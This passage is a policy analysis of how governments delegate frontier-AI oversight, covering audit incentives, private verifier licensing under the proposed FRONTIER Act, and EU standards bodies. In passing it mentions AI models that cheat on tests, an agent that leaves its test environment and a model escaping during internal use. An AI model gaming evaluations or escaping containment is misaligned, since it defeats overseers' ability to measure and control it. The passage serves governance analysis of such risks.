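An overseer who can't judge the substance of a decision tends to check the paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that many audits had become rituals that gave comfort without testing the underlying work. The body under review then has a reason to put its effort into work the overseer can see. For example, staff at an AI standards body might write 300 pages to justify a cut-off instead of running another experiment.

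Requiring more documents would make this worse. A better remedy is an overseer who understands more. One way to achieve this, included in ARI's plan, is for government examiners to always do some of the examinations themselves, however many private verifiers there are, so that they keep their skills and have their own results for comparison. That costs money, and few people could do it.

Fear of blame can make a standards body too cautious. An official who approves a model that later causes harm will face a public hearing, while one who delays a useful model will rarely have to answer for it. Some of this caution is welcome in AI, since the harm from being too lax may be permanent, but it can also discourage officials from adopting better tests. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves thinking only under certain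 conditions. People reason more carefully when they expect to explain their decision process to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they must justify a choice they have already made, they mostly defend it. An overseer should therefore ask how the body is making its decision before the body commits to an answer.

Blame also discourages people from reporting problems. Australia's committee recommends that regulators shouldn't be able to penalize a company using incident information it was required to hand over, though they could still investigate independently. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots who promptly report their own unintended violations to a programme run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty. A company could report a serious failure quickly to protect itself, so the protection shouldn't extend to reckless conduct.

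Review also takes time. FERC took six months to approve the physical-security standard, even though it had demanded the standard urgently. Hassabis wants tests that change perhaps every quarter, so two more versions would be due by the end of a six-month review. Deadlines for the overseer help, but they can lower the quality of review. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times.

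Adapting FINRA's system could save time where delay is most dangerous. A standards body's changes to tighten a test could take effect on filing, with the overseer free to suspend them later, while changes to loosen one would have to wait for approval. Developers would object that they could face sudden restrictions based on weak evidence, and they would need a quick way to appeal.

### Choosing between trust and accountability

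Five conditions help to decide between the two models. Some of them point in opposite directions for frontier AI.

| Condition | Trust works better when | Accountability works better when | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Public figures would soon expose a bad trustee | The overseer can compare results with instructions | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
| Aligned aims | The body already wants what the legislature wants | The body has reasons to favour someone else | Depends on who appoints and pays the body; poor for one that developers control |
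| Overseer's expertise | The overseer can recognize good people but can't judge their decisions | The overseer can judge the decisions | Scarce in government |
| Speed | Decisions can't wait for approval | Decisions can wait | Tests go out of date within months |
| Reversibility of error | Someone can correct a mistake later | A mistake could be permanent | Excessive strictness is usually reversible; excessive laxity may not be |

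Delegation to a trustee and delegation based on accountability both work better with a measurable goal, so the lack of one doesn't favor either. Without such a goal, a legislature can't tell a good trustee from a negligent one, and an overseer who punishes bad outcomes may be punishing bad luck. Both then have to judge the body by how it reaches its decisions, which takes expertise.

The need for expertise and speed favours trusting the body, while conflicting aims and the risk of irreversible harm favour holding it accountable. The last two concerns should usually count for more when the decision is how much risk to accept or whether to relax a standard. A government can hire experts and set deadlines, although both are hard, but it can't undo a catastrophe or easily change what a company earns from a release. The case for trust is stronger for choices such as how to score a model that cheats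 on a test, provided that the body has no stake in the score and publishes its reasons.

If a standards body explains its decisions well for several years, and rules against powerful developers when the evidence requires it, the legislature has grounds to relax some controls. A legislature that starts with full trust will find it harder to add controls later, since the body and the industry will both have got used to the freedom.

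### Experimentalist governance

Both models assume that somebody knows the goal well enough to write it down for a trustee or an agent. The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin developed a third approach for cases where nobody knows the goal that well. In a 2008 article on the European Union, *Learning from Difference*, they called it experimentalist governance.

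It runs in a cycle. Central and local bodies first agree on a broad goal and on provisional ways to measure progress. The local bodies then get wide discretion in how they pursue the goal. In return, they must report regularly on their progress and take part in peer review, in which others working on the same problem compare results and question their methods. The participants then use what they have learned to revise the goal, the measures and the procedures.

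Peer review avoids part of the expertise problem, because the reviewers do the same work and can recognize a weak explanation. The approach also needs pressure on those unwilling to cooperate. Sabel and Zeitlin describe "penalty defaults", outcomes so unattractive that everyone prefers to take part. For AI, a developer that refused to share its results could face a strict fixed rule, such as a ban on releasing models above a low cut-off.

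European water policy was one of their examples. A directive adopted in 2000 required member states to achieve "good" water status but let them choose most of the measures, while national officials met to compare methods. In 2018 the European Environment Agency found that only about 40% of surface waters had good ecological status. The directive's strict scoring explains part of the low figure, but sharing knowledge clearly did not make governments carry out costly measures.

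American nuclear power has a stronger form of peer review. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose review teams include staff from other companies' plants. The institute repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and senior executives left the company in 1988. The peer reviewers had understood the problem first, but the company changed its leadership only after the regulator stepped in.

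An AI version might let each developer use its own safeguards while evaluators and engineers from other laboratories examined the results. The regulator would then raise the minimum to match the safeguards that proved effective. ARI's revision cycle is similar because a developer that demonstrated a stronger safeguard could prompt a stricter standard for everyone. But ARI leaves the conclusions to the regulator and doesn't have developers review one another. Nguyen and colleagues make the compatible suggestion that an AI body certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of single test results, and regularly revise its own measurement methods as the science matures.

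Peer review would be harder in AI than in nuclear power. American nuclear plants mostly served separate local markets, so their owners lost little by helping one another, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. With only a handful of companies, reviewers might also go easy on a developer that would soon be reviewing them. Independent evaluators could replace some of the company reviewers, if developers gave them enough access to understand what they were reviewing.

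The cycle also relies on learning from failures, which is acceptable when a government can repair the damage, as with a polluted river. For the most serious risks, a regulator would have to set a firm limit first and allow experiments only below it. The reports would have to cover near misses, such as an agent that left its test environment but did no damage, so that the regulator could learn from them before a catastrophe happened.

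## Licensing private verifiers in American law

A government that can't hire enough experts to supervise AI developers can license private organizations to do most of the work and then supervise those organizations. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed this for AI in December 2019. The independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the FRONTIER Act grew out of this idea, but they would have much less power than Hadfield and Clark proposed.

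### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the published version of the proposal, starts from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. If they leave the details to industry groups, unelected people end up making choices about values.

Under this proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators develop ways to achieve that outcome and sell their services to companies. Every company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. A regulator whose clients miss the government's target risks losing its licence.

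These private regulators could set requirements for their clients, monitor them and, with government authorization, fine them. One might build software that modifies the algorithms in a client's cars. Hadfield and Clark want to attract investment in such technology, which they think government engineers have little incentive to invent.

The licence is supposed to stop competition from lowering standards. Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government made sure they all achieved the required outcome. This could work for self-driving cars, because anyone can count accidents. It is much harder for catastrophic risk, where a careless regulator may have a perfect record until the first disaster.

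In Hadfield and Clark's example from frontier AI, licensed companies would test whether models could help terrorists make biological weapons. A government group of experts would decide whether each company's testing justified "high confidence" that a model was safe from the best-known attacks, and would work out more precise criteria over time. The government would therefore have to judge the testing methods, a skill it was already short of.

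They accept that the government would still need its own experts, but they expect five or ten regulators to be easier to supervise than a thousand companies. That advantage mostly disappears at the frontier, which has only a handful of developers. They also warn that a market with two or three customers may be too small to support competing regulators.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

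The policy researcher Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version of the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. A developer that joined and met the standards would be protected from tort lawsuits (claims for compensation for injury or damage) over harm that users caused by misusing its models.

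Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse of a technology with so many uses. Fraud victims, for example, can't sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a telephone. He also notes that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, and that judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would end up writing its first safety standards.

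The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or a model that escaped while the developer was using it internally. Legislators could also restrict it to incidents that cause less than, say, $500 million in damage. Another option is to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims try to disprove it.

A voluntary system attracts only developers that gain from joining. The incentive Ball proposes is protection from lawsuits, which is valuable for ordinary harms but adds little for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer anyway. It may therefore be weakest for catastrophic risks, which matter most.

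Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar exchange in California's legislature in 2025. Under that year's version of his bill, SB 813, the state attorney general would designate the private bodies, and certification would give developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Another California bill, AB 1405, was less ambitious. Its 2025 version would make auditors enrol in a state register and let the public report misconduct, but the state wouldn't approve each auditor's methods.

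### The most lenient verifier

If developers can choose their verifier, they may choose the one that requires the least of them. Stricter verifiers would then lose clients and have to relax their standards or close.

Ball's proposal would make it risky for companies to use a lenient verifier. Suppose companies A and B both pick a verifier known for leniency, and B's poorly supervised model causes major harm. The commission could revoke the verifier's licence, and A would lose its legal protection along with B. Each company would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier that others were using to escape scrutiny.

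This works better the more likely the commission is to act. If a lenient verifier saves a developer $20 million a year and the legal protection is worth $200 million, the developer gains by choosing that verifier unless the chance of losing the protection is above 10% a year. Ball describes the penalty as a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so a merely careless verifier might have little to fear. The commission would also hesitate to expose several of the country's most valuable companies to lawsuits at once.

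Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied how a government should pay private regulators so that they invest in good tests. In their model, a regulator first chooses to be high-quality or low-quality. Being high-quality costs 1 unit and gives the regulator a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company. A low-quality regulator has no such cost but never detects unsafe companies. AI companies observe this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only when they face a high-quality regulator.

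The government can pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Or it can pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. With their payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's average profit is as follows:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
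|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a regulator that pays for better tests deters the unsafe behaviour it would earn money for catching. With no one left to catch, regulators learn to stop investing in tests, and companies go back to being unsafe. The vigilant incentive rewards high quality in the bottom row, where the regulator's choice determines how companies behave.

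In Bova and colleagues' simulations, many regulators became high-quality where society most needed them, but not all did. When companies are always safe, a regulator earns more by cutting its spending, and this complacency can let unsafe behaviour return. Very generous payments also supported strict regulation even where the risks were low.

The vigilant incentive requires the government to find out what regulators missed, which the model assumes it always does. A simple extension of the model shows that if the government found only half of the missed failures, the payment would have to exceed 2 units instead of 1. If it found one in ten, the payment would have to exceed 10. Private verification therefore still needs government inspectors, although they could check just a sample of the verifiers' work.

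The model doesn't show whether developers would favor lenient verifiers, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. In the model, 50 companies learn by copying successful competitors, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that large AI companies may plan further ahead.

### Who decides what under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make private verification compulsory for "very large" developers. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Under the July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the main decisions would fall to the following people:

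| Decision | Who makes it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | Congress | A model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Which companies need an IVO | Congress | An Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them |
| What a developer's safety framework must contain | Under Secretary | First rules due within 180 days, then a review every year |
| Which capabilities count as dangerous in a model | Developer | Its published framework must explain its risk thresholds |
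| Which tests and methods to use | Each IVO | The Under Secretary must find the IVO's plan adequate |
| Whether a developer's controls are good enough | The IVO | A report at least every six months |
| Whether an IVO keeps its licence | Under Secretary | Must revoke it after making any of several findings |
| Whether to stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Only for an "imminent catastrophic risk" |

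The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, a new Commerce Department official. The text gives CAISI no role in defining acceptable risk, contrary to the Washington Examiner article. Congress would define acceptable risk by weighing the likelihood and size of the benefits against those of the risks.

This definition allows more useful models to be more dangerous. Suppose an IVO estimates that a model will bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. Another model with the same risk and only $50 billion in benefits fails. Under a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe, both models would pass or both would fail.

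The definition also compares total benefits with total risk. Because the first model's benefits already outweigh its risk, the developer could leave out a $10 million safeguard that would halve that risk. A stricter definition would require every safeguard that reduces expected harm by more than it costs.

Nobody can estimate these figures reliably, and the bill doesn't explain how to measure benefits or whose benefits count. Testing companies have no special knowledge of what a model is worth to society. The Under Secretary could settle these questions through the minimum requirements that the bill calls for in IVO assessments. If those requirements leave them unsettled, two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and developers would have a strong reason to prefer the more optimistic one. Private verifiers would then be making a value judgement that Congress had only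 nominally made.

### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, an organization would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would recommend and check corrective action, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on these decisions, much as Hadfield and Clark suggested.

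The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after finding that an IVO:

- submitted a misleading or inaccurate plan
- departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work
- lost its independence from the AI industry
- uses methods that new technology has made obsolete
- broke its other duties under the law
- verified models that turned out not to meet the acceptable level of risk mitigation.

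An IVO could escape the last of these by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles the vigilant incentive, since the IVO keeps its reward unless it missed something. It could also encourage defensive reports, because an IVO that lists every conceivable weakness is better protected than one that identifies the two most serious. However, an IVO that wants to keep its clients has a reason not to list too many.

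The rule on obsolete methods is a useful response to the speed of AI development, because the government could revoke a licence without waiting for a disaster. But verifiers will probably use similar tests. If a new model made those tests unreliable, as GPT-5.6 Sol did to METR's, every IVO's methods might become obsolete at the same time. The Under Secretary would then have to revoke all the licences or avoid finding the methods obsolete.

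An IVO's loss of its licence would also affect developers less than under Ball's proposal. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no protection from lawsuits, so the IVO's clients would only have to hire another verifier. That could be difficult if there were only two or three IVOs, and the Under Secretary would then be reluctant to close one. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

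The bill protects the verifiers instead. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would be protected. This makes sense because few organizations could insure themselves against a catastrophe. But Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning, partly because the law shielded those agencies from liability for their mistakes. The agencies also lacked the formal government oversight that IVOs would have. With lawsuits largely ruled out, the threat of losing a licence would have to be the main incentive for IVOs to assess models carefully.

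### Thresholds that only go up

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold and those for revenue and spending, but lowering any of them would require a new law. The Under Secretary would have to consider raising them at least every two years.

One reason to raise the thresholds is that, as Ball points out, the frontier moves quickly, so a fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary models from smaller companies. But training methods also become more efficient, and a model trained with half as much computing power may one day be just as dangerous. The bill tells the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that capture the developers who pose catastrophic risk, and to account for advances in efficiency. Those advances will often be a reason to lower the computing threshold, but the Under Secretary couldn't do that.

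Officials could only loosen the rule, which is the opposite of the strict ceiling that the delegation model recommends when permissive errors are the main concern.

The Under Secretary could also weaken the system by not licensing any IVOs. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the date when the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so without such a licence the duty would never begin. Even if the first licence came on the day the licensing rules were due, developers could wait about 18 months after the bill became law.

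### When a verifier finds the controls inadequate

Suppose an IVO examines a very large developer and concludes that its safeguards against cyberattacks are too weak. The IVO recommends restricting a model's access to hacking tools until the developer has better monitoring. The developer disagrees because it would lose customers.

The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary on the same day. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a version of the report, with sensitive details removed.

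By day 30, the government and the public would know that the IVO considered the safeguards inadequate. But the model could stay on the market unchanged, because the bill doesn't clearly give anyone the power to make the developer follow the recommendation.

The IVO has no such power. It can't fine its client, as Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could, or withdraw a certificate, as Ball's could. The bill doesn't make release depend on the IVO's approval. The IVO can report violations to the Attorney General, but the violations that carry penalties include failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, not responding to its report or misleading the government, not ignoring the IVO's advice. The bill also doesn't stop the developer from replacing the IVO afterwards.

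The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check the findings or see whether the developer has fixed the problem. This power is valuable because the vigilant incentive depends on such spot checks. But a second critical report wouldn't bind the developer any more than the first did. The Under Secretary could write a stricter minimum requirement for every developer's framework, but would first have to publish a draft and consider comments, which usually takes months.

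The Attorney General could act if the developer had promised the same restriction in its own published framework, because the bill requires developers to comply with their frameworks. A court could then impose the bill's daily penalties and order the developer to comply. A developer with a vague framework would be much safer from this than one that makes specific promises. A developer could also violate the bill by falsely claiming that it planned to fix the problem, since the bill prohibits material misrepresentations, so openly refusing to fix it would be legally safer.

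A court might still conclude that Congress meant developers to act on an IVO's findings, because one sentence refers to "corrective action obligations" and the Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But the second phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, so a developer could reasonably argue that it applies only to IVOs.

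Publishing the verifier's report might be enough in many cases. Business customers may not want a model that its verifier called unsafe, and victims of a later attack could use the report as evidence in court. These pressures are weakest when a model is very profitable or when the developer has removed the most alarming details from the public version.

Congress could fix this without letting private companies issue binding orders, which would raise constitutional doubts. If a developer rejected a recommendation, Congress could give the Under Secretary 30 days to review the dispute and decide whether to make the recommendation compulsory. A public official would then be responsible for the decision, using the IVO's report as evidence.

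### Emergency orders

If the IVO decides that the weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral or answer it by any deadline. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement.

A Secretary who does act can issue a provisional order that immediately suspends or restricts the model. The developer normally gets advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order expires after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever comes first. A developer that asks for a hearing on the first day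 could therefore bring the expiry forward to about day 38.

To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons before the provisional one expires. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days needs a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order could lead to a penalty of $10 million per day and, for wilful violations, up to 10 years in prison. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges before the final order was issued.

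These limits make it harder for a Secretary to suspend a model indefinitely on old evidence. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some of the informal pressure the White House used in 2026, though an official could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds.

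The word "imminent" may restrain the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of one of the listed disasters. A Secretary could therefore argue that a risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away. An emergency order could then cover the IVO's cyberattack case after all, whereas a narrower reading would make the Secretary wait until an attack was close. Congress should choose between the two readings, because the current wording could let the same official treat one developer more leniently than another by switching between them.

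### Private verifiers or a government evaluator

Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation, which support private verifiers, mainly argue that methods must change as fast as AI does. Ball adds that one regulator tends to impose one approach on everyone, while several could specialize, for example in open models or in small companies that build AI agents. Private bodies could also pay higher salaries than the government.

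Critics such as Americans for Responsible Innovation would have a federal regulator judge whether a developer's framework is adequate and let private bodies check only whether the developer follows it. The FRONTIER Act instead leaves the judgement of adequacy to IVOs and has ordinary auditors check whether developers follow their frameworks.

The arguments for private verifiers are strongest for developing and running tests, where competition could produce better methods. They are much weaker for deciding how much risk the public should accept in return for a model's benefits. Competition could make that judgement worse, because the verifiers' customers are the developers rather than the public. It would make sense to let several licensed bodies test the models and have a public official decide disputed cases.

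That official would need capable staff, and the United States doesn't yet have many. Without them, a licensing office would have to rely on the verifiers' evidence, just as a weak government evaluator would have to rely on the developers'. Licensing therefore doesn't solve the shortage of government experts. Its main advantage is that a small number of them could compare the work of several verifiers and investigate where the results differ.

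### State laws and the next Congress

The July version of the bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targeted. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, including those on compensation for injuries.

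The effect on state verification schemes would depend on their design. A voluntary scheme like the 2025 version of SB 813 would probably survive, because it wouldn't force developers to do anything. A register like AB 1405's probably would too, because it would regulate auditors instead of developers. A state law that made developers hire a verifier would not survive.

Representative Trahan has since begun to change the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen the rules on reporting safety incidents. Developers would face new disclosure and audit duties when they use AI systems to build new models with few people involved, known as recursive self-improvement. Representative Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had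 not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

The bill had not become law by early December and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so Trahan would probably have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that her party, the Democrats, won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. That is enough to control the committees in the new Congress and pass a bill in the House. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trahan will therefore still need some Republican support, which may be harder to get if Obernolte leaves.

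Her change to the clause on state laws would affect the balance between Washington and the states, and it could also let states close the gap in the federal bill. If stricter state laws survive, a state such as California or New York could require developers to carry out an IVO's recommendations or explain to a state official why they shouldn't have to, even if Congress doesn't.

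## European standards bodies and the Commission's control over them

The European Union already lets private organizations write detailed AI rules that have legal force. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, private standards organizations write harmonised standards for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to recognize them. For general-purpose models, which include every frontier model, independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers can choose to sign. The Commission's AI Office enforces the legal duties that the code covers.

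| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models, with a safety chapter for the most capable |
| Who writes the text | CEN-CENELEC, through a committee on AI | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| Who can reject it | The Commission; Parliament and member states can object later | The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states |
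| Benefit of following it | A legal presumption of compliance | A recognized way to show compliance, but no presumption |
| Time from start to first recognized text | About 41 months | About 10 months |

### From request to legal effect

A harmonised standard starts with a request from the Commission that names the subjects, the legal requirements and the deadlines. The Commission negotiates much of this in advance with the standards organizations, member states and civil society groups. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request, but once they accept it, they control the drafting.

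Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, then writes the standards by consensus. Most of its members join through national standards bodies. Anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and the national bodies decide on the final text.

In most fields, outside consultants check whether a draft standard meets the law, but for AI the European Commission does this itself. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explained that it had enough expertise in the AI Office and its own research centre. About a dozen officials had practised in February 2025 by reviewing every draft, and had found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together.

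If the Commission approves a standard, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but they have to show that their method is good enough. Parliament or a member state can object to a citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

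The Commission can reject a standard but can't rewrite it, much like FERC with NERC's standards for the power grid. It also has to judge each standard against a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC, which says that requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible. Few frontier AI tests could meet those criteria today. For example, a standard based on METR's time horizons would need a rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats.

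### Missed deadlines and the first standard

The Commission sent CEN-CENELEC its first request for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. CEN-CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then a revised one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable.

The AI committee is CEN-CENELEC's largest, with more than 1,000 experts. Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* (2026) that the committee had 40 projects published or under way in November 2025 and intended 31 of them to become harmonised standards.

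In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's leadership announced in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The plan also removed some of the usual stages before publication. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the plan could damage consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

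The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, including a provider's procedures for developing, documenting and maintaining its systems. Its legal effect is narrow, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The Commission cited the standard in October, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A provider can therefore gain legal certainty about its procedures before the standards on accuracy or cybersecurity are finished.

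The other requested standards were still in development in October. Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists 18 documents published by the committee and 35 in development. These counts make the committee look much closer to finishing than it is, because the 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards weren't ready. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (a 16-month delay) for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 (a 12-month delay) for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

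In Aghion and Tirole's terms, EU lawmakers had formal authority over when the duties would begin, but CEN-CENELEC had some of the real authority because companies were waiting for its standards. A legislature can avoid losing this authority by having a substitute for the standards ready before the deadline.

### Common specifications

The AI Act does provide for a substitute. Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and a company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. As enacted in 2024, the article allows this in any of four situations:

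- no standards organization accepts the Commission's request
- the standards arrive late
- they don't comply with the request
- they do too little to protect fundamental rights.

The Commission must also find that no suitable standard is cited in the Official Journal or likely to be cited within a reasonable time. It has to consult an advisory forum, and a committee of member states can block the text. If the Commission later cites a CEN-CENELEC standard on the same subject, it must repeal its own version.

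In 2025, the delay in the standards met one of the four conditions for common specifications, but the Commission still didn't adopt any. It told the Ombudsman that it wasn't planning to, because it valued standards that reflect current technology and a consensus among industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

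This restraint is defensible, because officials who can recognize a flawed draft may not be able to write a good replacement, and a rushed specification might last only until the standard appeared. But by announcing that it had no plans to use the power, the Commission gave up much of the pressure it could have put on the committee. Companies that disliked a strict draft had little reason to fear something stricter from the Commission, and delay gave them more time before the duties applied. They therefore had an incentive to slow the work, though nobody has shown that they deliberately did so.

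The Commission now wants wider use of such alternatives. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) summarizes a proposal of 6 October 2026 for a new regulation on European standards. The regulation would set clearer deadlines, make it easier to use alternative technical specifications and cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four. Parliament and the member states have not yet approved it.

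### Granted and enlisted authority

Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, studied how the Commission influences standards bodies after handing over the drafting. They compared CEN-CENELEC with ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, and with ISO and IEC, two international bodies that work together on AI. They examined more than 50 documents and interviewed ten people between October 2024 and March 2025. The interviews were off the record, so other researchers can't check them, and Hennessy and Mügge acknowledge that they had to rely largely on whoever was willing to talk.

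They place the Commission's relationships on a scale from delegation to orchestration. Under delegation, the government can take back the authority it granted. Under orchestration, the organization takes part voluntarily and has its own authority, so the government can only encourage or discourage it, for example with money, endorsement or public criticism.

The Commission's relationship with CEN, CENELEC and ETSI is closer to delegation than to orchestration, because EU law gives them the exclusive right to develop harmonised standards. Its relationship with ISO and IEC is closer to orchestration, because they could carry on with their work if the EU stopped recognising them, though they would lose some credibility.

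Even over the European bodies, the Commission has less power than a simple principal would have over its agent. CEN and CENELEC are private associations that mostly have their own money and staff, and only about 20% of their roughly 19,000 standards are harmonised. If the EU withdrew their authority, they would keep most of their other work, and the Commission would have no replacement ready.

Hennessy and Mügge found 11 tactics in six broad categories. Some are "hard", meaning that they rely on law or on the power to withdraw something. Others are "soft", such as persuasion. The main examples are:

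| Means of control | How the Commission used it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal recognition | Criticized the voting power of large companies in ETSI; a 2022 law then reserved decisions on requested standards for national bodies | Withdrawing recognition would disrupt the whole system |
| Standardisation request | Put ETSI behind CEN and CENELEC on AI and asked for expertise in fundamental rights | Most influence over content ends once the bodies accept |
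| Funding | Helps to pay for all three European bodies | They have other income |
| Endorsement | Assessed AI standards itself instead of relying on consultants | Rejecting a draft causes more delay |
| Persuasion | Promoted the idea of "trustworthy AI", which ISO and the OECD adopted | Depends on timing and on who is arguing |

ETSI's funding from the Commission and the neighbouring EFTA countries fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. The Commission was unhappy with ETSI at the time, but nobody has publicly explained the cut, so it may not have been a punishment.

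The Commission's power over endorsement has had a clearer effect. ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and adopting it would have saved time. The Commission ruled it out for the Act's quality management requirement because it mainly covers risks to the organization, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC had to write EN 18286 instead. If the Commission had approved ISO/IEC 42001, companies could have gained a presumption of conformity by managing mainly the risks to themselves.

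Informal influence depends more on who attends the meetings. Seven Commission officials follow the AI committee as non-voting observers. The Commission says they explain the law and take no part in drafting. Committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials did speak up when a draft conflicted with the Act. Both accounts could be true, since the committee has reason to heed an objection from the institution that will later accept or reject its text, even if the officials can't vote. One Commission policymaker told Hennessy and Mügge that knowledge wins arguments in standard-setting, not political pressure.

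### When control damages the system

Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy use of these tactics could undermine the legitimacy of European standards. Companies and governments elsewhere accept the standards partly because they come from an independent, consensus-based process. If the Commission appears to dictate the result, other countries may do the same or stop cooperating.

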